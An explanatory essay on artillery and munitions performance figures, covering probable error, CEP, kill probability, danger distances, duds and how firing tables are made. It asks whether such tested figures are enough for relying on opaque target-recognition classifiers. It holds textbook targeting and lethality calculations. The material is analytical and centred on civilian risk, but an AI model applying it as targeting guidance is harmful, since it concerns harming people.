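# Firing Tables, Kill Probabilities and Opaque Classifiers: Is a Tested Performance Figure Enough for a Commander?

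## The figures commanders are given for a weapon

Armed forces use test figures to describe a weapon's performance. Trials measure how far its rounds scatter, how likely a round is to destroy its target, how far fragments fly and how many rounds fail to explode. Commanders rely on these figures when they fire. Few commanders could design the weapon or explain in detail why it performs as it does, and armies have mostly accepted this. Developers can now give the same kind of figures for trained software that picks out targets, but even its designers cannot fully explain its performance. People disagree about whether the old practice is a precedent for relying on test figures for this software.

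Suppose an officer with a 155 mm howitzer is targeting an enemy mortar position 6,000 metres away. The nearest houses of a village stand 200 metres behind the mortar, on the line of fire. The officer has a handful of numbers to work with and needs to know what each one measures. Engineering drawings of the howitzer would not help with this decision.

### Scatter

Shells fired from a howitzer land in a scattered pattern even when the crew keeps the same settings, because the shells' muzzle speed, their weight and the wind all vary a little from shot to shot. Gunners call the centre of the pattern the mean point of impact. The probable error is the distance from that centre, along one axis, within which half the rounds fall. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) works through a case close to the officer's.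 For a 155 mm howitzer firing a given propelling charge to 6,000 metres, the firing table (the gun's book of settings, corrections and expected scatter) lists a probable error of 15 metres in range and 4 metres in deflection (left or right). In range, then, half the shells land within 15 metres of the centre, 82% within 30, 96% within 45 and 100% within 60. The last figure is rounded, since on a bell curve about 7 rounds in 1,000 fall further out than that. The manual also excludes erratic rounds from the pattern.

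The houses are more than 13 probable errors behind the mortar, but that margin is much smaller than it looks. Lebegern (1973), in *On the Misuse of Field Artillery Firing Tables*, a report from the U.S. Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, called probable error probably the most misunderstood quantity in the table. The tabled value measures the scatter of shells around their own mean point of impact, not around the target. The mean point is itself some way off the target, by an amount that depends on how the gunners found the range. For a 155 mm howitzer at 6,000 metres, with an observer correcting the fire and a different charge from the manual's, Lebegern put the probable error at 19 metres around the mean point and 51 metres around the target.

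With the larger figure, the houses are only about four probable errors from the target, and on a bell curve roughly 4 rounds in 1,000 would land at least that far beyond it. Those rounds would be clustered, because an error in the mean point of impact shifts every shell in a mission together. Most missions would put no shells near the houses, but a rare one would put several there.

Commanders use probable error to decide how close to friendly troops or civilians a gun may fire, and from where. Shells land in a pattern nearly four times as long as it is wide, so a howitzer would scatter them less towards a village if it fired from a position that put the village to one side of the line of fire.

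For bombs and missiles a single figure usually covers both axes. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the rounds are expected to fall. Planners use it to judge whether a weapon is accurate enough for a target of a given size, and how many they will need. If the scatter is circular and centres on the aim point, the share of rounds landing within any distance R follows from the CEP alone:

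P(within R) = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 10 metres, half the rounds fall within 10 metres. The share that falls within 20 metres is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, or about 94%, where the exponent is (20/10)² = 4. The share within 30 metres is 99.8%.

*Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002), a set of teaching notes from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, derives the formula above by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution centred on the target, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The chance of landing within R is then 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²). Setting that to one half gives CEP = 1.1774σ, and substituting back gives the formula. Each of these assumptions can fail. Washburn warns that people apply the formula where the error along the line of fire is much larger than the error across it, and there it is at best approximate. This applies to the howitzer, whose pattern is 15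 metres by 4.

CEP is a worse guide when the pattern is off-centre. If the CEP is still 10 metres but the rounds group around a point 20 metres from the target, the share landing within 20 metres of the target drops from 94% to about 41%, even though the weapon is as consistent as before and the figure on its data sheet is the same. Wrong coordinates are enough to cause this. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) uses the term "target location error" for the gap between where a target is and where planners think it is. It also separates precision (how tightly repeated results group) from accuracy (how close they come to the true value). A CEP that leaves out target location error is, in effect, a measure of precision.

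### Kill probability, danger areas and duds

The single-shot kill probability is the chance that, under stated conditions, one round or missile destroys or disables its target rather than just landing close to it. The number is meaningless unless "kill" is defined. For a parked aircraft, the Air Force guide distinguishes damage that prevents take-off for at least 4 hours, damage that prevents it for at least 24 hours, and damage beyond repair that leaves the aircraft fit only for scrap. One bomb can have a different kill probability for each.

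Staff use the figure for weaponeering, which means choosing the type and number of weapons needed for a desired effect. If one round has a 40% chance of a kill, three rounds have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³), provided their errors are independent. Washburn treats correlated errors separately, because a misaligned sight or a wrong target location puts the same error into every shot, and the probabilities can no longer be multiplied in this way. Firing more rounds does little to overcome such errors.

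A planner also can't choose a target by kill probability alone. In an example from the U.S. Air Force guide, an attack has a 70% chance of damage against a parking area with 10 aircraft, or 40% against one with 30. The second attack is the better choice despite its lower percentage, because it destroys 12 aircraft on average rather than 7. The guide also cautions that weaponeering yields a statistical average and "does not predict the outcome of every munition delivery". That limit applies to every figure in this section, so the officer near the village, who is about to fire a single mission, has only averages over many to go on.

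A weapon danger area is the ground and airspace that rounds or fragments may reach with more than an accepted probability. It comes from the safety rules for training ranges, where it determines how much land staff must clear before anyone shoots. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Range Design Criteria and Specifications* (2012) describes the template that staff lay over a map as a boundary of "prescribed risk", specific to the type of range, the weapon, the munition and the highest elevation of the barrel. People outside the boundary still face some risk, but no more than the accepted level. A NATO publication, *Guidance on the Development of Weapon Danger Areas/Zones* (2015), derives such boundaries from probability distributions.

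Rules differ on whether the boundary should allow for human error. The U.S. Army's range safety pamphlet bases its danger zones on computer modelling or laboratory data and excludes human error, so the zones are adequate only when trained people follow the published procedures with safety equipment that works. The British rules include a margin for the firer's mistakes in the cone of fire, which is the spread of shots that a range must contain. For a rifle firing single shots at a static target on a built range, the cone extends 40 mils to either side, or about 40 metres at a kilometre. For trained snipers it extends 12 mils. An officer who uses a range danger area to judge the risk to a village would need to know whether it allows for human error.

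The dud rate is the share of munitions that fail to explode as intended. It affects how many rounds to fire, but near a village it matters more because villagers return to fields where no one has cleared the unexploded shells. At an illustrative dud rate of 2%, a mission of 50 shells leaves an average of one live shell in the ground. Even on a training range with no civilians, the U.S. Army pamphlet requires firing to stop after a dud grenade, or any other dud that may be an immediate hazard, until disposal specialists have cleared it.

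### Classifiers

All of these figures describe what happens after a shell is fired at a chosen aim point. A person has already decided that the object at those coordinates is a mortar. If the officer instead has a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, software helps choose the aim point, because the munition can circle over the area and pick out military vehicles with a camera.

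Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades, generally by rules that programmers wrote and that anyone with access to the code can read. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of air defence systems that fire when an incoming object is moving within a set range of speeds and on a certain trajectory.

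A classifier is software that assigns what a sensor picks up to a category, such as tank or truck. Developers can write rules for it, but for images they mostly train it. They collect and label a large number of pictures, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the software until its outputs match the labels, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. Developers usually stop the training before the software is used on new images, but some systems keep changing in use, which the ICRC notes makes them even less predictable. The performance figure comes only from a separate set of test images, because no developer can show the software every scene it will be used on.

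Such software often attaches a score to each answer. The ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car whose image recognition returns "94% pedestrian", and asks what that number means for reliability. On its own, it means little, because it is an output about one image. A test figure would be the share of correct answers over many images, and the two may differ.

A classifier used to detect tanks can report a tank where there is none (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is there (a missed target). Developers can usually get fewer false alarms but more missed targets by raising the score at which the software reports a tank, or the reverse by lowering it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) assumes that a military acting in good faith will choose conservative settings, accepting more missed targets to get fewer false alarms.

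The share of a classifier's reports that are wrong depends on what is in the area as well as on its tested rates. Suppose that a classifier finds 95% of tanks and wrongly reports 1% of trucks as tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 2,000 trucks, it will on average correctly report 9.5 tanks and wrongly report 20 trucks as tanks. About two thirds of its reported tanks are then trucks, even though both test figures are unchanged. Putting an object in the wrong category is called misidentification, and the most serious form for the officer is a civilian vehicle reported as a military one.

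Engineers call a system like this opaque, or a "black box", because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Wood gives two reasons for this. The software may combine too many interlocking functions for a person to work through, even if doing so would be possible in principle, or its method may prevent people from understanding its reasoning at all, as with deep neural networks. Once its training has stopped, an opaque classifier will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, but there is no rule that a person could read, check, and use to predict its answer to a new image.

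### How often, in which conditions, and why

It is easy to confuse knowing how often a weapon works, knowing in which conditions it works, and knowing why it works. The distinction draws on the ICRC, which separates reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability. It then divides predictability into knowing the outcome in given circumstances and knowing the process behind it. In its example, an anti-personnel mine may go off every time enough weight presses on it, and its mechanism is well understood, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when.

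All three kinds of knowledge exist for the howitzer. The firing table gives the expected scatter and the corrections for nonstandard conditions. Ballisticians know why those corrections are as large as they are, because warm propellant burns faster and throws the shell further, while a worn barrel fires it more slowly. The officer may know none of this physics and can still use a table made by people who do. The developers of an opaque classifier can measure how often it is right on a set of test images, but they know the conditions in which it works only as far as those images cover them. Nobody can fully explain why it works in the way a ballistician can explain why a shell went too far.

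Does the long practice of firing on test figures justify relying on them for such a weapon? One answer is that test figures are enough, because a soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it does not can use it responsibly without knowing why. This is close to Wood's position. The opposing answer is that they are not enough, because without some understanding of why the software gives its answers, nobody can tell whether a new scene is like the ones in the test. A third answer is that they are enough only within a stated operating envelope that limits the kind of target, the place and the time.

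## How a firing table is made and read

In the U.S. Army's firing table for a 105 mm howitzer, the row for 5,000 metres with the strongest charge lists an elevation of 166.6 mils and a probable error of 10 metres in range. (A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, so the barrel points a little over 9 degrees above the horizontal.) Staff computed this row from equations of motion that they had fitted to test shots at a handful of elevations. Probably none of those shots was fired to 5,000 metres.

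*The Production of Firing Tables for Cannon Artillery* (Dickinson, 1967) describes how the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories produced the tables.

### The test firings

A howitzer has several propelling charges, typically seven, so that it can reach near targets as well as far ones. Each charge needs its own set of tables. The typical programme for the 105 mm howitzer in Dickinson's report has 120 rounds per charge, or 840 in all. Crews fired 10 or 20 rounds at each of seven elevations, from 5 to 65 degrees in steps of ten, and another 10 at a steeper angle.

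Some of these groups also measured the effect of nonstandard ammunition. At 15 degrees, the crew fired ten rounds with propellant at the standard 70°F, alternating with ten at 125°F. At 25 and 35 degrees they did the same with propellant at 0°F and −40°F. At 55 degrees they alternated shells half a pound lighter than the standard 33 pounds with shells half a pound heavier. Alternating the rounds means that a slow change in the wind affects both kinds about equally.

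To measure muzzle velocity, the crew magnetised each shell and fired it through two wire coils just in front of the gun. A chronograph timed the shell between the coils, and staff used that time to calculate its speed at the muzzle. Hourly balloon readings gave the wind, temperature and air density at different heights, and staff interpolated between readings to estimate the weather for each group of ten rounds. They also recorded each shell's weight, time of flight and point of impact. They investigated any round that looked out of line with the others, but discarded it only if they found a cause, such as the wrong charge.

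### From 120 rounds to a full table

The equations treat the shell as a particle, which has weight and meets air resistance but has no length and does not wobble. Along the line of fire, the shell's acceleration is

−(ρVK/C)(u − w) + r

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the shell's speed, u the part of that speed along the line of fire, w the wind in the same direction, and r a small term for the rotation of the earth. K is the drag coefficient, which depends on the shell's speed relative to that of sound. Ballisticians usually measured K in separate firings on instrumented ranges. C, the ballistic coefficient, starts out as the shell's weight divided by the square of its diameter. Similar equations describe the vertical motion, with a term for gravity, and the sideways motion.

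Staff fitted the model to the test firings by adjusting C. A program computed a trajectory using the measured muzzle velocity and weather, then compared the computed range with the average range of the ten rounds. If the computed range was too short, the program raised C by a sixteenth and recomputed the trajectory. It kept adjusting C until the two ranges matched.

C therefore has to account for whatever the equations leave out. Shells fired at high angles tilt away from their direction of travel near the top of their flight and meet more drag. The model treats the shell as a particle, which can't tilt, so staff made up for the extra drag by letting C vary with elevation above 45 degrees. Dickinson acknowledges that the model matches the two ends of the trajectory but not the path between them, and that its flight times are too short, so staff added a fitted correction. A fuller model that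 also followed the shell's rotation already existed, but one howitzer table needed about 200,000 trajectories. These took about 20 hours of computer time with the simple model and would have taken about 10,000 with the fuller one.

Once C was settled, the program could calculate the elevation for every 100 metres of range up to the maximum of 11,500 metres. The 5,000-metre row falls between two tested elevations. With the strongest charge, a round reaches roughly 3,200 metres at 5 degrees and roughly 6,900 metres at 15 degrees. Firing ten rounds at every listed range instead would take about 1,150 rounds for this charge alone, and the results would apply only to the weather on the days of firing.

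Some corrections rely more on measurement and others more on computation. For propellant temperature, test rounds showed that at −40°F the shell leaves the barrel 13.1 metres per second slower than standard. According to the equations, each metre per second lost shortens a 10,500-metre shot by about 18 metres, so a charge this cold would drop the shell about 240 metres short. For wind, staff computed trajectories through a 50-knot wind and divided the change in range by 50, without firing a special series of test rounds. Lebegern notes that proving grounds did not fire when the wind was above a set speed.

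Even the probable error comes from a fitted formula:

P² = (Pv × Rv)² + (Pe × Re)² + (Pc × Rc)²

P is the probable error in range. Pv, Pe and Pc are the probable errors in muzzle velocity, angle of departure and ballistic coefficient, and Rv, Re and Rc are the changes in range from a one-unit change in each. Staff measured the variation in muzzle velocity and chose the other two probable errors to fit the observed scatter. The best fit sometimes made one of the squares negative, which is impossible, so they used a method that forced it to be positive.

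The probable errors are less reliable than the elevations. Ten rounds locate the centre of a pattern fairly well, but an estimate of scatter from them is typically off by about a quarter. Dickinson's program also computed each group's probable error in two ways and used the smaller, which tends to make the gun look more precise than it is. Lebegern warns that the curve fitted to probable errors very often differs a good deal from the measured scatter.

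The U.S. Navy used much the same method with even fewer rounds. *Exterior Ballistics*, a chapter of the Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, describes firing four to seven shots at each of five elevations, repeating one elevation, and calculating the rest of the table from the equations.

A firing table is mostly the output of a physical model fitted to a small number of careful shots. One disagreement about classifiers is over whether that model is what justifies trusting the table.

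### How computation took over

Computed firing tables date back to at least the 1860s. *A Checklist of Obsolete Artillery Firing Tables, U.S. and Foreign* (Miller, 1978) lists an Ordnance Department publication of gun ranges from 1863 and a book of "theoretical ranges" calculated from a formula in 1866. By the First World War, ballisticians everywhere used a method devised by the Italian Siacci. According to *Ballisticians in War and Peace*, a history of the U.S. Army Ballistic Research Laboratories, the method was accurate as long as the gun was not elevated above 15 degrees.

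During the war, armies began firing at much higher angles, over the heads of their own infantry and at aircraft. The shells climbed into thinner air, which Siacci's method could not handle. The French law of air resistance that ballisticians had used for decades also proved wrong for the new long-nosed and streamlined shells at supersonic speeds. Test shells often overshot or fell short of their predicted range. Although ballisticians understood much about why shells fly as they do, they still had to fire them to find out where their equations failed.

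The U.S. Army's old test site at Sandy Hook, New Jersey, had less than four miles of land range. On 6 August 1917, Congress authorised a new site, Aberdeen Proving Ground, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, and its crews fired their first test round on 2 January 1918. Observers in towers along thirty miles of shoreline plotted where the shells hit the water. By the end of the war, Aberdeen's range firing section had reported on more than 10,000 shots and compiled more than thirty firing tables.

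Major Moulton, an astronomer from the University of Chicago who headed the Army's ballistics branch, introduced numerical integration, which calculates a shell's flight in many short steps. It worked at any elevation but took a lot of arithmetic, and the Army's staff completed only eighty trajectories with it before the First World War ended. In the Second World War, the Army needed tables faster than people could compute them by hand and with mechanical aids. It therefore paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945.

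### One reading, step by step

The U.S. War Department's *Firing Tables, Gun, 16-inch, Seacoast, Mk. II Mod. 1 (Navy)* (1942) includes a worked example for a coastal gun that fires a 2,100-pound shell. The target is 19,340 yards away on the map. The listed elevations assume standard conditions, including no wind, propellant at 70°F and air of a fixed density, so the gunner looks up how far beyond or short of the target each departure from these conditions would make the shell land.

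| Condition | Effect on range (yards) |
|---|---|
| Target lower than the gun | +324 |
| Rotation of the earth | +47 |
| Shell lighter than standard | +28 |
| Estimated loss of 18 feet per second in muzzle velocity | −202 |
| Propellant at 62°F | −202 |
| Headwind of 6.6 miles per hour | −29 |
| Air 2°F warmer than standard | −5 |
| Air 6% less dense than standard | +366 |
| **Total** | **+327** |

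Without correction, the shell would fly 327 yards too far. The gunner subtracts that from the map range and looks up the elevation for 19,013 yards, which is 172.6 mils, about 4 mils lower than the elevation for the map range. The gunner calculates direction separately and moves the barrel 13 mils to the left, mostly to offset the sideways drift caused by the shell's spin.

A shell on this trajectory climbs almost 3,000 feet and passes through layers of air with different winds. For the wind and density figures, weather staff work out the single steady wind and single density that would have the same overall effect as all the layers together, and send those to the guns.

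At 19,000 yards the table lists a probable error of 45 yards in range and 6 in deflection. The table's own probability chart then gives the share of rounds that should fall within a given distance of the centre of the pattern:

| Distance short of or beyond the centre | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 probable error (45 yards) | 50% |
| 2 probable errors (90 yards) | 82% |
| 4 probable errors (180 yards) | 99.3% |

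These shares hold only around the centre of the pattern, and the corrections determine where that centre lies. In this example, a 1% error in the reported air density moves the whole pattern 61 yards, which is more than the probable error, and the probable error column does not allow for this shift. Each page does have a footnote warning that the column lists "the proving ground probable error".

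### Scatter is not accuracy

Lebegern wrote his 1973 paper because gunners were overlooking that kind of warning. The figure in the table comes from firings under unusually good conditions. Professional gunners weighed every shell, kept the propellant at a constant temperature, aimed with external instruments more precise than the sights on the gun carriage, and made repeated checks before firing. An ordinary battery has none of these advantages, so its shells may well scatter more.

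The larger problem is that the figure in the table leaves out the distance between the centre of the pattern and the target, because the proving-ground crews were not firing at a target. Lebegern calculated how much this matters at different ranges for the 155 mm howitzer with an observer correcting the fire. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the scatter and the error of the centre.

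| Range (metres) | Probable error around the centre of the pattern | Probable error of the centre around the target | Combined | Combined error as a multiple of the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 43 | 44 | 4.4 times |
| 6,000 | 19 | 47 | 51 | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 29 | 51 | 59 | 2.0 times |
| 14,000 | 42 | 57 | 71 | 1.7 times |

Anyone who takes the first column of errors as the gun's accuracy will overrate the gun at every range, and most of all at short range. Even if the gun were perfectly consistent, the combined error at 2,000 metres would only drop from 44 metres to 43.

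The Army made this mistake in its own training tests. To pass, a battery had to put rounds from several missions into a box eight probable errors long, which should contain 99.3% of rounds. But the Army calculated the box's length from the scatter alone. At 6,000 metres, that made it 152 metres long, when it should have been 408 metres, based on the combined probable error of 51 metres. Only about two thirds of rounds would land within the shorter length. Lebegern offers this as a reason some trained gunners failed.

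Other users made the opposite mistake and blamed the table. In what Lebegern calls the "should hit-did hit" method, they fired several rounds at a fixed elevation, adjusted the results for velocity and weather, and attributed any remaining difference from the listed range to errors in the table. He objects that the difference also includes every other error on that occasion. Only the Army's Firing Tables Branch, with data from many firings over many years, could separate these errors, and he says the table's error is generally among the smallest. Lebegern worked for the laboratories that produced the tables, so he had some reason to defend them, but British wartime evidence also supports his view.

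### Why gunners still watch where rounds land

*Errors and Mistakes*, a page on the website British Artillery in World War 2, describes an inquiry that reported in September 1945. The British Army had feared that perhaps only 7% of its predicted fire engagements were accurate enough. In predicted fire, gunners rely on the map, the weather report and the table without first observing any rounds. The inquiry found that the largest errors came from corrections for conditions on the day, mainly because batteries used weather data that could be several hours old. The next largest came from locating the target. Maps of France could misplace a road junction by up to 100 metres, so gunners read the target's height from the wrong spot. Batches of propellant also differed, and crews kept worn barrels in use for too long.

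An observer can correct for nearly all of this at once, while better tables would have done little about it. The observer watches where the first shell lands and orders a change in range that should put the next one on the other side of the target. Once the target is bracketed, the observer keeps halving the gap until it is 100 metres, then splits it once more and orders the main fire. Dickinson writes that gunners seldom hit with the first round except by coincidence, and that with an observer they hit with the third or fourth. Some error remains because the midpoint of the last bracket is not exactly on the target, which is partly why Lebegern's figures for the centre of the pattern are as large as they are even for observed fire.

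The observer doesn't need to know why the first shell missed. If it fell short, the order is to add range, whether the cause was a head wind, a worn barrel or a bad map. Gunners don't separate the causes in their records either. Under the War Department tables, they treat the difference between the calculated range and the range that worked as an error in muzzle velocity, and apply it the next time they fire. The Army manual that Lebegern quotes also groups all the unknown variations together as "velocity error". Part of that error may never be explained. Trials during the war showed that muzzle velocity varied from day to day and that the guns of a troop tended to vary together, and according to the British website, nobody fully understands why even now.

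Correcting fire this way works only if someone can see where the shells land and the error stays roughly the same from one shell to the next. Wind and propellant temperature change over hours, so a correction from the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Correction also can't help with the first shell. If there are houses 200 metres behind the target, the rounds most likely to land among them are the ones fired before the observer has corrected anything.

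## How kill probabilities, danger areas and dud rates are worked out

A firing table predicts where a shell will land, but not whether it will destroy anything there. For that, staff need a kill probability, which they build from simpler figures. Take an anti-tank missile with invented numbers. In 95% of firings it works, meaning that its motor, guidance, fuze and warhead all function. When it works, it hits the vehicle 80% of the time, and when it hits, it disables the vehicle 70% of the time. The single-shot kill probability is the product:

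0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.532, or about 53%

Each figure applies only to the missiles that got through the stage before, so the 70% is a share of hits, not of all missiles fired. In *Damage accumulation and probability of kill for gun and target engagements*, Chircop and Kachoyan (2018) call the likelihood of hitting the target "susceptibility" and the probability that a hit kills it "vulnerability".

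Out of 100 such missiles, on average 5 fail, 19 work but miss, 23 hit without disabling the vehicle and 53 disable it. A commander who sees only the 53% cannot work out the other figures. A missile that never missed but had a weaker warhead could have the same kill probability (0.95 × 1 × 0.56). It would be the better choice near a village, because the first missile's 19 misses could hit the village.

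### Repeated shots

If one shot has a kill probability p, the probability that at least one of n shots kills the target is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Missiles fired | Probability of disabling the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 78.1% |
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 95.2% |

A commander who wants at least 90% therefore needs four missiles. The formula assumes the shots are independent, which they are not if all four go to the same wrong coordinates, for example.

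The answer of four is also sensitive to small errors in the hit rate. If the missile hit 81% of the time instead of 80%, three missiles would reach 90.2%. A trial of 100 missiles measures an 80% hit rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the staff could not tell from a trial of that size whether they need three missiles or four.

A target that survives one hit may also be easier to finish off with the next. Chircop and Kachoyan describe two common ways to handle this. Analysts either treat each hit as an independent chance of a kill, or set an exact number of hits that kills the target. Both methods implicitly assume something about how the number of hits needed varies. Suppose a boat takes four hits to sink on average. If the hits are independent, a quarter of such boats sink at the first hit and about a third are still afloat after four. If the number is fixed, every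 boat sinks at exactly the fourth hit.

Shells and bombs can destroy a target without touching it, so for these weapons analysts combine hitting and killing in one calculation. Washburn uses a damage function, which is the probability that a weapon kills the target if it lands a given distance away, and averages it over all the places where the weapon might land. The simplest version has a fixed lethal radius R, inside which every target dies and outside which every target survives. A more gradual version falls off with distance along a bell curve of width b. If the scatter is circular and centres on the target, the fixed-radius version gives simply the chance of landing within R, by the formula behind the CEP. With σ again as the standard deviation of the scatter, the bell curve gives

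b²/(b² + σ²)

With a lethal radius of 10 metres and a σ of 5 metres, the fixed-radius model gives a kill probability of 86%. A bell curve with the same total lethal area (b² = R²/2 = 50) gives only 67%. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's assumption about how damage fades with distance. Washburn notes that the bell curve generally suits weapons that kill by fragments better than those that kill by blast pressure. He also points out that nearly all such analysis treats a target as either killed or unscathed, which is often unrealistic.

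### Where the parts come from

Crews measure reliability fairly directly, by firing missiles in trials and counting the ones that work. Accuracy figures have to combine more inputs. Thompson (2002), in *A Solution to the Weaponeering Puzzle*, a briefing on how the United States produces these figures, lists aiming error, target location error, the weapon's own scatter, whether the crew finds the target, and the effects of enemy defences and countermeasures. According to the U.S. Air Force targeting guide, the official accuracy figures combine weapons tests with aircrews' operational experience. They are meant to estimate what crews will achieve in real conditions, which is worse than the best result on a range. The guide states that some data "simply is not available and must be extrapolated".

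The chance that a hit kills is the hardest part to measure, because it depends on what the weapon strikes inside the target. *Historical Perspectives on Vulnerability/Lethality Analysis* (Klopcic and Reed, 1999) gathers recollections from analysts who developed the methods. To find a target's vulnerable area, the basic unit in these methods, analysts multiply the area each component presents to the weapon by the probability that a hit there kills the target, then add up the results. The figures below, again invented, show how the missile's 70% could arise for a vehicle that presents 10 square metres.

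| What the missile hits | Presented area (m²) | Chance that a hit there disables the vehicle | Vulnerable area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew compartment | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Engine | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Fuel tank | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **7.0** |

If hits fall evenly over the vehicle, 7.0 out of 10 will disable it. The areas and the percentage change with the angle from which the vehicle is hit. The percentage also depends on the definition of a kill. For tanks, analysts separate loss of movement, loss of firepower and complete destruction. The Air Force guide adds time limits. A plan may require one vehicle to stop within 5 minutes of a hit, while 20 minutes is soon enough for a truck further back in the column.

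The probabilities in the third column come mostly from firing at real targets. After the Second World War, the U.S. Air Force had hundreds of worn-out aircraft, and crews flew many of them to Aberdeen Proving Ground. Gunners there fired bullets, shells and fragments into running engines, cockpits and fuel tanks, and aircraft specialists judged the damage. In 1959, testers in Quebec fired anti-tank rounds at vehicles that included American M47 and M48 tanks. Analysts used the results to list about 120 components and estimate how much of its fighting value a vehicle would lose if each one were knocked out. Klopcic and Reed's contributors recall that the list remained the basis of vehicle assessments for about 25 years.

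Nobody can shoot at every component from every angle, so analysts calculated what they couldn't test. At first they traced the path of each fragment by hand across engineering drawings. They noted every part it passed through and used equations fitted to test firings to estimate how much speed and weight it lost. A full assessment of one target could take up to two years. In the 1960s, analysts began tracing the paths by computer, which was far quicker, but a mistake that would once have spoiled a single path could now put the whole result out by orders of magnitude without anyone noticing.

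Congress provided a check on these models in 1987, when it required live-fire tests of major weapon systems before full production. The requirement followed a dispute over tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle. Systems had to be tested with any fuel, ammunition and crew they would carry in combat, with the crew simulated. According to the preface to Klopcic and Reed's collection, several systems had been tested this way by 1990, and the results differed significantly from the models' predictions.

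A kill probability, like the howitzer's figures, does not account for the choice of target. Most vulnerability studies assume that the crew has already detected the vehicle and hit it.

### The joint manuals

Until the 1960s, each American service estimated the effects of its own munitions. Lawrence Ullyatt, one of Klopcic and Reed's contributors, recalls that the methods were inconsistent and the results tended to make the munitions look good, so that nobody would question buying them. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the services for a joint manual. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, made up of specialists from across the services, prepared the first one in 1967. Its charter, which Thompson dates to 10 December 1968, made it responsible for a shared set of data and methods. The charter limited the group to weapons already in production, to keep it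 out of arguments over what to buy.

These books became the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals. In 2002, a new entry took about two years, and commands had asked for entries on about 660 targets. Specialists gathered intelligence on a target, built a geometric model of it and worked out which parts were vulnerable. They then calculated the effect of a given warhead and combined that with delivery accuracy to get a probability of damage. Thompson acknowledges that the manuals are only as credible as the models behind them, and that testing the models is expensive, complex and slow. He also complains that testers and modellers do not focus on each other's work.

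Agreement between models is a weak substitute for such testing. Klopcic and Reed's collection describes a joint model for air-to-air missile warheads, on which the group spent several million dollars over eight years. Its results matched those of the older Air Force and Navy models, and many analysts took this as a reason to keep using the old ones. The match showed that the new code was consistent with the old, but the models would also have agreed if they all shared a mistaken assumption.

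The manuals have since become planning software. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, the Pentagon test office's report for the 2025 fiscal year, describes the current tools. One program uses imagery to work out a target's precise three-dimensional coordinates. Weaponeering software then combines the weapon's characteristics, its delivery accuracy and the target's vulnerability to estimate the aim point, the delivery conditions and the number of weapons needed for the desired effect. Another tool estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops. The tools have more than 18,000 user accounts and supported over 500 strike packages in fiscal 2025. The report's most visible examples of their use are operations from January 2024 to June 2025 in which U.S. forces used about 3,600 weapons.

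Planners can look up a figure only if someone has analysed that kind of target. The 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* called the tools and data for attacking ships, submarines and small boats insufficient or non-existent. By 2025 the group had issued a first set of damage cards for ships and was still working on submarines. To check its predictions, the group also collects data on real strikes, and in 2022 it did so for tens of thousands of strikes.

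### From fragments to a distance

The officer with houses 200 metres behind the mortar also needs to know how far away a shell is dangerous. To find out, test crews first set off a shell inside a ring of panels. They count the holes and recover fragments to measure how many fragments the shell throws in each direction, how heavy they are and how fast they fly. According to DOT&E, testers have also begun to track fragments with cameras.

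Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a shell throws 2,000 dangerous fragments evenly in all directions, and that a standing person presents half a square metre. At a distance of r metres the fragments have spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr², so the average number that strike the person is

2,000 × 0.5 / 4πr² ≈ 80/r²

At 10 metres that is 0.8 fragments, which means a 55% chance of at least one hit. At 100 metres the chance is 0.8%, and it never reaches zero at any distance. Testing can improve the curve, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the curve can give a danger distance. An acceptable risk of 1% gives 89 metres, and 0.1% gives 282 metres.

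Real calculations are more complicated. A shell throws most of its fragments out sideways in a band, and air slows the light ones until they are harmless. The shell may also burst well away from the target, so analysts have to combine the fragment pattern with the scatter in where shells burst. A gun that scatters more at long range needs a larger safety distance there, even with the same shell.

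American forces call the result a risk-estimate distance when it concerns their own troops. In U.S. fire-support manuals, the usual threshold is a 0.1% probability of incapacitation. The traditional calculation is for a soldier lying down in winter clothing and a helmet, who counts as incapacitated if unable to take part in an assault within five minutes. A villager standing in a doorway is easier to hit and has no helmet, and an injury that falls short of this definition of incapacitation may still kill. An officer who used this distance to judge the risk to villagers would therefore underestimate it.

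The definition of harm is also changing. DOT&E reports that researchers delivered a first model of brain injury from blast in 2025 and planned to validate it in 2026. The model is meant to inform decisions about firing close to friendly troops.

The chance of being hit also depends on the number of rounds. In the simplified example, one shell that bursts at the mortar's position gives a person at the houses a 0.2% chance of being hit. For a mission of 50 shells, the chance rises to about 9% if the person stays in the open throughout. Staff therefore need to know whether a probability is for one round or for the whole mission.

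### Fixed and probabilistic danger areas

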